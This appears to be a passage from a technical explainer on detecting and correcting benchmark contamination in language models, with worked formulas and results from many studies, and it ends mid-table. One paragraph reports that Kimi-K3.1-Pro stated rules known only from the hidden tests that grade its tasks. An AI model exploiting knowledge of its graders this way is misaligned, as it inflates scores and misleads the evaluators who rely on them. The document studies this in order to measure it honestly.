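Yonatan Oren and colleagues proposed a test in 2023 whose false-alarm rate can be calculated. It uses the order in which a benchmark file lists its questions. The evaluator joins the questions in that order, measures the probability the model assigns to the whole sequence, and repeats the measurement with the questions shuffled. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that was never trained on the file should be no more likely to favour that order than any other. With 99 random shuffles, there is then only a 1% chance that such a model assigns the published order the highest probability of all 100.

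This test works even when the answers are short, because its evidence comes from the order of the questions. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) groups it with other tests that strengthen a weak signal by pooling many related texts. A low p-value is good evidence that the model trained on the file, unless someone sorted the file by topic or difficulty, which could make its order easier to predict. A high p-value is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because the test would miss contamination if the developer shuffled the questions before training or if the questions were scattered over separate web pages. The test also needs probabilities for the text in the prompt, which many commercial services don't provide.

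Benchmark creators can make later detection easier by adding a watermark before they publish. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes rewriting a benchmark so that its choice of words carries a hidden statistical pattern, then checking whether a model's predictions favour that pattern. In experiments on models with 1 billion parameters, detection became more certain when the watermark was stronger and when the model had seen the benchmark more often in training. The method can't be used for SimpleQA, which has been public since 2024 without a watermark. Questions of nine or ten words also leave little room for rewording.

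### Asking the model to complete the question

An evaluator who can see only a model's replies has to get it to reproduce the benchmark's text. *Time Travel in LLMs*, by Shahriar Golchin and Mihai Surdeanu, describes a test in which the prompt names the benchmark, gives the first part of an item and asks for the rest. A close match with the original suggests exposure, particularly if the model does worse without the benchmark's name. The test can work well on a long passage with unusual phrasing, but it is less reliable on a short question. Given "Who received the IEEE Frank", a model with good general knowledge can supply "Rosenblatt Award in" without having seen the question. Only the year distinguishes the benchmark question from similar ones, and the model might guess that too.

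Golchin and Surdeanu later turned the idea into a quiz. Another language model rewrites each question several times, and the tested model has to pick out the original. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) used this quiz on a new set of medical exam questions and found negligible contamination. The paper advises caution about the result because the quiz normally gives the model the dataset's name, which may be little help if the name isn't well known.

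Reddy M and Karmakar hid the longest content word in each of their 513 MMLU questions and asked six models to fill it in. In a second task, they revealed the correct option and asked for the text of a missing wrong option. On average, they flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised on one task or the other. They take the gap between this figure and the 13.8% from web search as a sign of hidden exposure, but guessing could account for much of it. In the Rosenblatt question, for example, the hidden word is "Rosenblatt", which anyone familiar with the award could restore. The exact wording of a wrong option is harder to guess without exposure, and the models reproduced it for only 14.2% of questions on average.

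In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) measured how well such tests detect questions deliberately leaked to a model. They chose 600 questions that a model had answered wrongly, trained it on 300 of them for ten passes, and used each test to try to tell the two halves apart. Flagging all 600 as leaked would give an F1 score of 66.7%. The best all-round test, which prompts the model to write out the answer options, scored 82% to 88% on MMLU and 96% to 100% on HellaSwag. A test that keeps only the last seven words of a question and checks whether the model still answers correctly scored 51% to 69% on MMLU, and was below 66.7% for three of the four models.

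The successful test can't be applied to SimpleQA, which has no answer options. The seven-word test could be, but the last seven words of the example, "the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010", are the whole question except for "Who received". Ten passes is also heavy exposure, so all these tests would probably do worse on a question that a model had seen once or twice.

### Letting the model continue past its answer

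A model writing out benchmark questions that weren't in its prompt is much stronger evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), from the research group GAIR and Xinxu AI, looked for this in four base models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base and Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. A base model has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant, and it continues whatever text it receives.

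The researchers used 20 benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, science and coding. For each test question, they gave the model between three and eight solved examples followed by the question. The software normally stops a model once it has answered, but the researchers disabled every stopping rule, so the model kept writing until it reached a limit of between 256 and 4,096 tokens. Base models often go on to write further questions in the same format. The researchers compared these questions with the benchmark's test set, leaving out everything in the prompt.

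Under the strict matching rule, a test item counts as leaked only if one generated item contains the full question, all its options or background text, and the reference answer. The rule ignores differences in capitalisation and spacing, but a paraphrase or an equivalent answer doesn't count as a match. For coding problems, the model has to reproduce the benchmark's own solution.

In one run, ERNIE answered a question from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science, and then wrote out 15 more in the order of the test file. Fourteen of them matched the originals completely. On HumanEval, ERNIE and MiMo both reproduced a problem, including its misspelling "examble". The next table gives the percentage of test questions leaked on six of the benchmarks.

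| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 0.3 | under 0.1 | 0.3 | under 0.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.4 |
| MMLU | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| GPQA-Main | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |

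The study then took each model's scores from separate runs with normal stopping rules and recomputed them, counting every leaked question as wrong. It calls this zero-credit score an Anti-Hack score. ERNIE dropped from first place to last when the scores were averaged over the 20 benchmarks.

| Model | Average score (%) | Average with no credit for leaked questions (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
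| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |

The losses don't measure how much leaked questions inflated the scores. ERNIE's OpenBookQA score fell from 98.6% to 14.2%, but the other three models scored between 88% and 96% with no leaked questions, so ERNIE would surely have answered most of the questions correctly without having seen them.

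About a third of the small losses for DeepSeek and Hy3 (0.5 of 1.5 points for DeepSeek) comes from WinoGrande, a test of whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to. WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that has one sentence in its prompt can write the other without having seen it. All four models "leaked" between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande this way. The researchers warn against reading these matches as leakage but still removed them from the averages.

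Of the 20 benchmarks, TriviaQA is the most similar to SimpleQA, and its low figures are encouraging. No model produced more than about 50 of its 17,944 questions. Some of those matches may be coincidences, since a short trivia question is easier to invent than a whole coding problem with a misspelling. But a low count does not show that a model never saw the questions, and the researchers say the same of a count of zero.

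Their own results show that the strict rule can miss many memorised questions. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval but has different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced the full question for 98.8% of HumanEval+ problems, yet only 6.1% counted as leaked, because the code that followed usually didn't match the HumanEval+ solution. The rule would also miss all reworded copies, so Soofi S would score zero even if it wrote out its paraphrased GPQA questions word for word.

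Whether a model can recite a benchmark also depends on how the questions appeared in training. A model trained on the whole file may have learned to follow one question with the next. If each question appeared on a different web page, the model might have learned the answers without learning to list the questions in order. A model trained on the benchmark through reinforcement learning could be unable to recite any of its text.

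An evaluator usually can't run this test on a commercial chatbot, because the chatbot has learned to stop after answering and its provider controls the stopping rules. Related evidence is sometimes available, however. The same study gave Kimi-K3.1-Pro computer tasks graded by hidden tests. An automatic judge counted 9 of 63 tasks on which the model, while working on them, stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. When asked for its instructions in a task about writing four-part harmony, the model listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Factual questions have no hidden rules for a model to reveal, so SimpleQA has no direct equivalent.

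### Rewording the questions

A rewording test needs only the model's ordinary replies. The evaluator asks each question in its published wording and then in new words, and expects a model that has memorised the published text to do worse on the new version.

Models often lose accuracy when questions are reworded. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, reworded about 300 questions from each of the two parts of ARC, a school science benchmark. Two models with 7 billion parameters lost 6 to 10 points, although in a minority of cases a wrong answer became right. Navarro Carranza also found that some paraphrases had added or lost information, and a model can fail on those for reasons unrelated to having seen the original question.

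The 2026 MMLU audit by Reddy M and Karmakar has the same weaknesses and a smaller sample. They reworded 100 questions and tested six models. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 56.4% on paraphrases and 54.5% on versions that replaced key names with descriptions. They attribute these drops to reliance on familiar wording. But GPT-4o gained 8.9 points on the paraphrases, perhaps because it had written them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the scoring software misread its answers. The audit also reports two different average drops for the versions with descriptions, 7.0 points in the results by model and 11.5 in the results by subject, although both tables average the same six models.

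Because answers change in both directions, an evaluator should count gains as well as losses. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in both wordings, and 60 of its correct answers turn wrong while 45 of its wrong answers turn right. Looking only at the losses would suggest that the model had memorised 60 questions. The net loss is 15, or 1.5 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, ignores the questions that didn't change. If b answers turn wrong and c turn right, then

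z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (60 − 45) / √105 ≈ 1.5

If rewording were equally likely to make a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in seven, so it is weak evidence of any effect. With 105 changes, the split would have to be at least 63 to 42 to pass the usual threshold of 1.96.

A larger z would show that the model answers more accurately with the original wording, but exposure is only one possible reason. The paraphrases may be clumsier, or the model may decline to answer more often when a question looks odd. Running the same procedure on unpublished questions would show how much accuracy a model loses from rewording alone.

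### Results on SimpleQA

Only one published exposure test, which rewords the questions, seems to cover SimpleQA. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* does not include SimpleQA. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on up to 1,129 SimpleQA questions, mainly to study how consistent the models were. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question. Automatic checks discarded any that stayed too close to the original wording or changed its meaning, and human reviewers agreed with 96.9% of the automatic verdicts they checked. For each question, the researchers compared the grade on the original wording with the most common grade across the paraphrases.

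The counts and z values below are calculated from the published percentages. "Lost" means that a correct answer became incorrect or the model declined to answer, and "gained" means the reverse.

| Model | Correct, original wording (%) | Correct, most common grade (%) | Lost | Gained | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 38.4 | 45 | 46 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7 | 15.1 | 27 | 21 | 0.9 |
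| GPT-4o | 19.8 | 16.3 | 66 | 30 | 3.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 39 | 15 | 3.3 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 3.0 | 1.5 | 19 | 4 | 3.1 |

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Qwen-3 8B appear to have seen the questions if we judge by z alone. This is almost certainly a false alarm for GPT-3.5, because OpenAI used that model to help select the questions, so it was trained before the benchmark existed. Much of its drop in score came from declining more questions. It declined 54.4% in their original wording and 66.6% when reworded, while its accuracy on the questions it attempted stayed at about 20%. GPT-4o's rate of declining also rose, from 55.8% to 65.6%, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 45% to 47%.

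Qwen-3 8B declined to answer only slightly more often, but the comparison is unfair to a model that knows few of the answers. A model that can answer a question correctly in three wordings out of ten has some chance of getting the original right, while its most common grade across the paraphrases will be "wrong". This lowers a weak model's reworded score even if it has never seen the questions. Counting each paraphrase separately raises Qwen-3 8B's accuracy on them to 2.0%, which removes about a third of the drop. Comparing one original with one paraphrase would avoid the problem.

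Faghih and colleagues conclude that ordinary sensitivity to wording can look like contamination. A test that rewords the questions can also miss real contamination. GPT-4.1 lost and gained almost the same number of answers, but this doesn't rule out that it had seen the questions. A paraphrase of the Rosenblatt question still has to mention the award and the year, and a model that learned "Michio Sugeno" from the answer key could recall the name from those details just as well as from the original wording.

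## Sorting the questions and recomputing the score

To correct a score, an evaluator labels each question as one to trust or one to set aside, then uses the labels to recompute accuracy. Every correction depends on how many of the set-aside questions the model would have answered correctly without earlier exposure to them, which nobody can observe.

### Three rules for flagging a question

Memorised questions are those the model gets right only because it was exposed to them in training. A search rule flags a question if its text appears in the training data. A recitation rule flags it if the model can reproduce the benchmark's wording, and a closed-book rule flags it if the model answers correctly without tools. None of these rules flags exactly the memorised questions.

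| Rule | What it labels | Flags that are wrong | Memorised questions it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Exposed questions | Chance overlaps in wording; exposed questions that the model has forgotten or would have got right anyway | Reworded copies; answers learned from a teacher model or through reinforcement learning |
| Recitation | Questions whose wording the model can reproduce | Formulaic text that a model can guess; wording learned without the answer | Answers the model learned without learning to recite the question |
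| Closed-book | Known questions | Everything the model learned from ordinary text | Answers the model fails to recall on that attempt |

Results from a search rule depend heavily on how much overlap counts as a match. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) compared four such rules on 13 benchmarks and seven models. Each rule scores a question by how much of it occurs in the training text in runs of at least eight tokens, and flags it if the score passes a threshold. A high threshold misses real copies, while a low one flags chance overlaps, such as a school mathematics problem that shares the words "a mosaic with chips of" with an unrelated page. At the most lenient settings, up to about 90% of the questions in some mathematics and coding benchmarks counted as contaminated in the training data of the Pythia models, yet the models gained nothing measurable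 from them. Counting only the longest match worked best overall, because adding up fragments from different documents can make an unseen question look familiar.

It also matters whether the training text included the answer. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) separates questions found without their answers from questions found with them, and most of the models it covers scored highest on the questions found with answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, describes how OpenAI's researchers checked by hand the benchmarks where their search had flagged many items but the recomputed score had hardly changed. They found that the flagged items often included false matches, or real matches that did not reveal the answer.

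The closed-book rule is useful for testing search agents, but it cannot correct a closed-book score. It flags every question the model answered correctly, so accuracy on the rest is 0% for every model.

### Overlap in older question sets

Researchers were sorting questions this way before web-trained chatbots existed. In 2020, they usually fine-tuned a model on a benchmark's training questions and then tested it on a separate set. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) checked how much the two sets overlapped in three benchmarks of short factual questions.

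A program could find repeated answers, but people had to judge whether two questions asked the same thing. For each of 1,000 test questions per benchmark, the annotators read up to 50 training questions with similar answers and looked for a paraphrase of the test question. On 100 questions that two people annotated, they agreed 93% of the time.

| Benchmark | Test questions with a paraphrase in training (%) | Test questions whose answer also occurs in training (%) |
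|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | 27.5 | 57.9 |
| Natural Questions | 32.5 | 63.6 |
| TriviaQA | 33.6 | 71.7 |

In a sample of 100 paraphrased pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two. Lewis and colleagues then split each model's score by type of overlap. BART and T5-11B answer closed-book, while Fusion-in-Decoder reads Wikipedia pages first. The last row comes from a program that finds the most similar training question and returns its answer.

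| Model and benchmark | All questions (%) | Repeated question (%) | New question, repeated answer (%) | New question, new answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, Natural Questions | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| BART, TriviaQA | 26.7 | 67.3 | 16.3 | 0.8 |
| BART, WebQuestions | 27.4 | 71.5 | 20.7 | 1.6 |
| T5-11B, Natural Questions | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| T5-11B, WebQuestions | 44.7 | 82.1 | 44.5 | 22.0 |
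| Fusion-in-Decoder, Natural Questions | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| Most similar training question, Natural Questions | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

On Natural Questions, repeated questions make up 32.5% of the test, and BART answers 67.6% of them correctly, so they supply about 22 of its 26.5 points. The lookup program does as well as BART without knowledge of the world. But memorisation does not explain the whole drop from left to right. Lewis and colleagues expected the questions with new answers to be harder because fewer of them would have common answers, such as countries and public figures. Even Fusion-in-Decoder, which could look the answers up, scored only 34.5% on these questions. It had trained on the same questions as the other models, so its drop also reflects both memorisation and harder questions.

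Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023), in *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?*, automated the sorting and found a way round the problem of unequal difficulty. They turned each question and each answer into an embedding and scored every pair of test and training items:

similarity = 100 × (similarity of the questions + similarity of the answers) / 2

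They kept a test item only if its closest training item scored below 60. They chose this cut-off by reading pairs until they no longer found any that could give an answer away. They then dropped items whose answers shared a word with the answer to the closest training item. On DROP, a reading test that requires simple arithmetic, the two filters left 652 of 3,277 questions.

They compared two versions of BART on those 652 questions, rather than comparing the 652 with the rest. One version had trained on two extra datasets of numerical exercises, which raised the score from 41.7 to 45.5, a relative gain of 9.0%. On ROPES, which tests reasoning about cause and effect, the score on 197 such questions rose from 41.9 to 52.6, a relative gain of 25.7%. Because both versions answered the same questions, the gains cannot come from one set of questions being easier.

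The method has limits for a benchmark like SimpleQA. Hartill and colleagues used questions that came with a passage to read and compared them only with fine-tuning data, so a question might still have been in the pretraining text. They also had to remove questions with numerical answers from DROP beforehand, because small numbers recur so often that the filter would have discarded most of those questions. SimpleQA's many date answers could cause the same problem.

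### Raw, clean-subset and zero-credit scores

Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions and a search rule flags 300 of them. The model correctly answers 270 of the flagged questions and 210 of the other 700. An evaluator can calculate three scores from these counts.

Raw score = all correct answers ÷ all questions = (270 + 210) / 1,000 = 48%

Clean-subset score = correct unflagged ÷ all unflagged = 210 / 700 = 30%

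Zero-credit score = correct unflagged ÷ all questions = 210 / 1,000 = 21%

The evaluator would like to know what the model would have scored without exposure. Assume for now that the flags are right, so all 300 flagged questions were exposed and the other 700 were not. The 210 correct answers then count in full, and the only unknown is the share of the 300 that the model would have answered correctly anyway. Call this share a:

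Score without exposure = (210 + 300a) / 1,000

Each of the three scores is this formula with a different guess for a.

| Assumed value of a | Score without exposure | Inflation (points) | Same as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21% | 27 | Zero-credit score |
| 30% | 30% | 18 | Clean-subset score |
| 60% | 39% | 9 | None of the three |
| 90% | 48% | 0 | Raw score |

The zero-credit score assumes that the model would have missed every flagged question without exposure. That is rarely plausible, but 21% is a lower bound because a cannot be negative. The raw score assumes that exposure made no difference. It is an upper bound as long as exposure never turned a right answer into a wrong one. If it did, the model might have answered more than 270 of the flagged questions correctly without exposure, and could have scored as high as 51%.

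The clean-subset score is an estimate, not a bound. It is fair if the model, without memorised answers, would have done as well on the flagged questions as on the others. If the two groups differ in difficulty, the score can be too high or too low.

Because the zero-credit score counts every flagged question as wrong, it falls even when the flags are meaningless. Suppose a model that scores 30% has never seen the benchmark, and a faulty search flags 300 of its 1,000 questions at random. The model's expected zero-credit score is 21%, while its expected clean-subset score is still 30%. Zero-credit scores are therefore a poor basis for ranking models with different numbers of flags. Clean-subset scores can also be hard to compare, because each model may be scored on a different set of questions. An evaluator can avoid both problems by scoring every model on the questions that were not flagged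 for any of them.

Singh and colleagues subtract the clean-subset score from the raw score and call the difference the estimated performance gain, which is 18 points here. To check it against chance, they divide it by σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the marks on the full benchmark and n is the number of unflagged questions:

z = 0.18 / (0.50 / √700) ≈ 9.5

A z this large rules out chance but does not show that exposure caused the gap, which is why Singh and colleagues describe the method as correlational. Using the most informative rule for each benchmark, they found a significant gain for all seven models on TriviaQA but for only two on Natural Questions.

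Meta's researchers used the same approach for Llama 3 and estimated that 52% of Natural Questions was contaminated, with virtually no effect on the score (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). A zero-credit score would have discarded about half of the model's correct answers for no good reason. Both teams also chose the flagging threshold by looking for a large or highly significant gain. This helps discard useless flags, but it can overstate inflation, since a threshold may look good partly by chance or because it separates easy questions from hard ones.

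### When flagged questions are easier or harder

The model in the example scores 90% on flagged questions and 30% on the rest. Some of that 60-point gap may come from differences in difficulty rather than exposure. People may quote questions about famous people more often than questions about obscure ones, which would make the flagged group easier. If the model would have answered 45% of the flagged questions correctly without exposure, its overall score without exposure would be 34.5%, and the clean-subset score of 30% is 4.5 points too low. If people mostly quote the hardest questions and the model would have answered only 15% of them correctly, its overall score would be 25.5%, and the clean-subset score is 4.5 points too high.

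A difference in difficulty can also hide inflation completely. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, acknowledges that memorisation might raise the raw score while the clean subset is just enough easier to hide the increase. Equal raw and clean-subset scores are therefore only weak evidence that exposure did not inflate the raw score.

Models sometimes score lower on the flagged questions than on the rest. In *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied a recitation rule to MMLU. They gave a model the benchmark's name, five examples and a question, and had it continue with the most likely token at every step. If the model wrote out the answer options exactly, they labelled the question memorised. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna each reproduced the options for 909 to 982 of the 14,006 questions. Accuracy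 on these questions was on average 47.2% lower than on the others. This is presumably a relative drop, because a fall of 47 percentage points would put such models far below the 25% expected from guessing.

Xu, Hu and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing rote memorisation from real learning. A model trained on a fact in only one fixed wording may store the string without being able to use the information, but a fact that appears in many wordings becomes usable knowledge. In support, they found that questions with strong signs of memorisation and weak performance were much further in meaning from their nearest neighbours than questions with weak signs of memorisation and strong performance. They also argue that the memorised questions were not unusually hard, since at most 70 of them for any model appear in MMLU-Pro, a version of the benchmark that leaves out simple questions.

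A more mundane explanation is that the rule flagged questions whose answers the models hadn't memorised. A model can recite all four options without having learned which is correct. It may also be able to copy them from the prompt. Every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject offers the same four choices, such as "Wrong, Not wrong", so a model that has just read five examples can repeat them. Xu, Hu and colleagues were aware of this and say they removed every question with an option that appeared twice in the dataset. But the full MMLU test set has 14,042 questions, including 895 moral scenarios, so a total of 14,006 means they removed at most 36. If the other moral scenarios stayed in, they could make up about nine-tenths of each model's "memorised" group, and the low accuracy would mostly reflect one unusual subject. The researchers' later experiments with newer models used a continuous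 measure of memorisation instead of this rule, and the pattern was weaker on school mathematics problems.

Whatever the cause, the result shows how a clean-subset score can mislead. If a model scores 50% on unflagged questions and 26.4% on the 7% that are flagged, its raw score is 48.3% and its clean-subset score is 50%. A naive comparison would suggest that exposure lowered the model's score by 1.7 points.

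A better correction needs an estimate of a. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used pairs of models with the same training, except that one model in each pair also saw test questions, between 1 and 256 times each. They could check estimates of a against the truth because the unexposed model shows how the exposed one would have answered without seeing the questions. The questions came from five benchmarks, including PopQA, which asks short factual questions.

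They drew repeated samples of 500 questions, 30% of them exposed. When exposure had nothing to do with difficulty, setting aside the exposed questions worked well. When the exposed questions were the hard ones, it left a sample that was too easy, and the corrected score came out too high. The remedy is to replace the model's answer on a suspect question with a prediction:

Corrected score = average over all questions of [p × q + (1 − p) × y]

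Here p is the probability that the question was exposed, q is the predicted probability that the model would have answered it correctly without exposure, and y is 1 if the model answered it correctly and 0 if not. When the labels are certain, as in the example, p is 1 for the 300 flagged questions and 0 for the rest, so the formula gives 21% plus 0.3 times the average q of the flagged questions. This average is the estimate of a.

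Predicting q well is hard. Wei, Li and colleagues tested predictors that used other language models to judge each question's difficulty, and three of them were off by an average of 16 to 24 percentage points on the easy PopQA questions. In the example, a 20-point error in a changes the corrected score by 6 points. Estimating p was easier and took as few as ten questions with known exposure. To get such questions, a developer has to "spike" the training data by inserting some test questions, which outsiders cannot do.

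An outside evaluator can make a rougher estimate using an older model that finished training before the benchmark came out. Suppose such a model answers 24% of the 300 flagged questions and 16% of the 700 others. The flagged questions are evidently easier, with odds of a correct answer about 1.66 times as high. Applying the same ratio to the 30% in the example gives

odds = (0.30 / 0.70) × 1.66 ≈ 0.71, so a ≈ 0.71 / 1.71 ≈ 42%

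and a score without exposure of about 33.5%, compared with a clean-subset score of 30%. The estimate assumes that a question that is easier for the old model is easier for the new one to the same degree. That is more doubtful when the two differ greatly in size or training data, or when the old model gets so few answers right that the ratio is mostly noise.

### Facts a model has stored but does not recall

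The closed-book rule can also produce wrong labels. If a model answers wrongly, the evaluator may conclude that the fact isn't in its parameters, but the model may just have failed to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google and the Technion in Israel, measured how often this happens. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions or tasks for each.

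To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the fact and asked it to continue the passage or answer a question about what came next. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either task were correct. To test recall, they asked four ordinary questions without the passage. Two followed the direction of the source text (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). A model had to answer all four correctly more than half the time, a stricter standard than the one for a known question in SimpleQA.

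| Model | Stored (%) | Recalled without reasoning first (%) | Recalled with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.8 | 43.8 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.5 | 14.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

GPT-5 had stored about a third of the facts without being able to recall them reliably. It recalled many of these when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning, models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored. If reasoning mainly helped the models to guess, the two rates should be closer. Reverse questions caused many of the failures. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. Rewording a question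 made no significant difference.

The passage may help a model infer an answer it never stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that could be guessed from the context. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers train on heavily, so models could have stored a smaller share of the answers to SimpleQA's more obscure questions. Even so, one wrong answer is poor evidence that a model hasn't stored a fact.

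Asking the same question several times reduces the error. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 30% of attempts. With one attempt, the question has a 70% chance of being labelled unknown. With eight attempts, the chance of no correct answer is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. If the model is right on only 10% of attempts, that chance is still 43% with eight attempts, and it takes 29 attempts to bring it below 5%.

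The evaluator must also decide how many correct answers make a question known. With eight answers, the 30% question would be labelled known 94% of the time if one correct answer were enough, but only 6% of the time if more than half had to be correct. The lower threshold suits an evaluator who wants to remove every question whose answer the model might have memorised, but it will also remove questions the model guessed correctly, especially where the answer is a year or one of a few well-known names. A majority rule is better for finding out which questions the model can answer reliably.

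Calderon and colleagues chose eight attempts because this kept the estimated share of facts answered correctly in most attempts stable to within about half a point. They estimated that running their whole test on a frontier model costs about $500. That covers at least 172,000 answers, so at a similar price eight answers to each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions would cost no more than about $100, though long reasoning would cost more.

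### Errors in the flags and the margin of error

The calculations so far took the exposure flags as correct. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) gives a formula for the clean-subset score when they are not. Let e be the share of questions that are exposed, and let FP and FN be the rates of false positives (unexposed questions that the test flags) and false negatives (exposed questions that it misses). If A and B are the model's accuracy on unexposed and exposed questions, then on average

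Clean-subset score = [(1 − e)(1 − FP)A + e × FN × B] / [(1 − e)(1 − FP) + e × FN]

The paper uses a model with 50% accuracy on unexposed questions and 90% on exposed ones. In its experiments, Min-K% Prob missed about 14% of exposed questions when set to flag 10% of unexposed ones. If 30% of the benchmark is exposed, these rates give a raw score of 62% and a clean-subset score of 52.5%, so filtering removes most of the inflation. If 60% is exposed, the raw score is 74% and the clean-subset score is 57.6%, still almost 8 points too high.

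This formula assumes that the exposed questions the test misses are typical of all exposed questions, but they are mostly the ones the model saw least. When Wei, Li and colleagues tried several likelihood tests on PopQA, the chance that a test ranked an exposed question above an unexposed one was about 55% for questions seen once, 72% for those seen 16 times and over 99% for those seen at least 64 times. Seeing a question only once probably helps the model less, so the formula may overstate how much missed questions distort the score.

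The next table uses the same 1,000 questions to show how the two corrected scores would change if the evaluator fixed an error in the flags.

| Error in the original flags | Clean-subset score after fixing it (%) | Zero-credit score after fixing it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 21.0 |
| The test missed 70 exposed questions, 63 of them answered correctly | 23.3 | 14.7 |
| The test wrongly flagged 30 questions, 9 of them answered correctly | 30.0 | 21.9 |
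| The test wrongly flagged 30 questions, all answered correctly | 32.9 | 24.0 |

Missed exposures distort the corrected score most, because the model answers those questions at an inflated rate and they all count towards the score. They also mean that the original zero-credit score of 21% was not a true lower bound. Wrong flags matter less. If the 30 wrongly flagged questions are typical of the unexposed ones, setting them aside does not change the clean-subset score. If they are facts that the model knows from ordinary text, setting them aside makes the model look worse than it is. Searches by meaning are especially likely to flag such facts wrongly.

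The model got only 30 flagged questions wrong, which limits how many ordinary questions the test could have flagged by mistake. If the model answers 30% of ordinary questions correctly, 42 mistakenly flagged questions would account for about 29 of those 30 errors, so there can hardly be more than 42.

Chance adds a further margin. The 95% confidence interval for the clean-subset score is

30% ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 700) = 30% ± 3.4 points

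or 26.6% to 33.4%. For the zero-credit score it is 18.5% to 23.5%, and for the raw score 44.9% to 51.1%. These intervals cover only the luck of which questions the benchmark happened to include. Missing 70 exposed questions moves the clean-subset score by 6.7 points, about twice the margin of error, and a published interval would give no hint of it.

The evaluator therefore needs to know how many exposures the test is likely to miss. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) point out in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* that a test may find nothing because the benchmark is clean or because the test is weak. They show that the power to detect contamination depends on the product of the share of exposed questions, the difference in the model's behaviour on seen and unseen questions, and the square root of the number of questions. If the exposed share halves, the evaluator needs four times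 as many questions for the same power. They recommend measuring the difference in behaviour beforehand, on control questions that the model is known to have seen or not seen.

The evaluator can also use controls to estimate the test's miss rate and include it in the calculation. Suppose the test flags 172 of 200 control questions that were certainly in the training data. The miss rate is 14%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 19%. If all 300 flags in the example are correct, a 14% miss rate implies that about 49 exposed questions remain among the 700 unflagged ones. Assuming the model also answered 90% of those correctly, its accuracy on the other 651 is 25.5%, not 30%. That accuracy ranges from about 23% to 27% across the miss-rate interval, before allowing for the 3.4-point margin for chance. The control questions need to resemble the benchmark and to have appeared about as often in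 training, because a test that catches text repeated 64 times could still miss nearly everything the model saw once.

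## Measuring inflation with new questions

The corrections described so far depend on flags, which miss reworded copies, and on a guess about how the model would have done without exposure. An evaluator can avoid both by writing matched new questions, which are written the same way as the public benchmark's but have never been published. If a model does much worse on the new questions, exposure may have inflated its public score, or the new questions may be harder. To check for a difference in difficulty, the evaluator also gives both sets to a reference model unlikely to have seen the benchmark.

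### Comparing the drops

Suppose the two models get these scores:

| Model | Public questions (%) | New questions (%) | Drop (points) |
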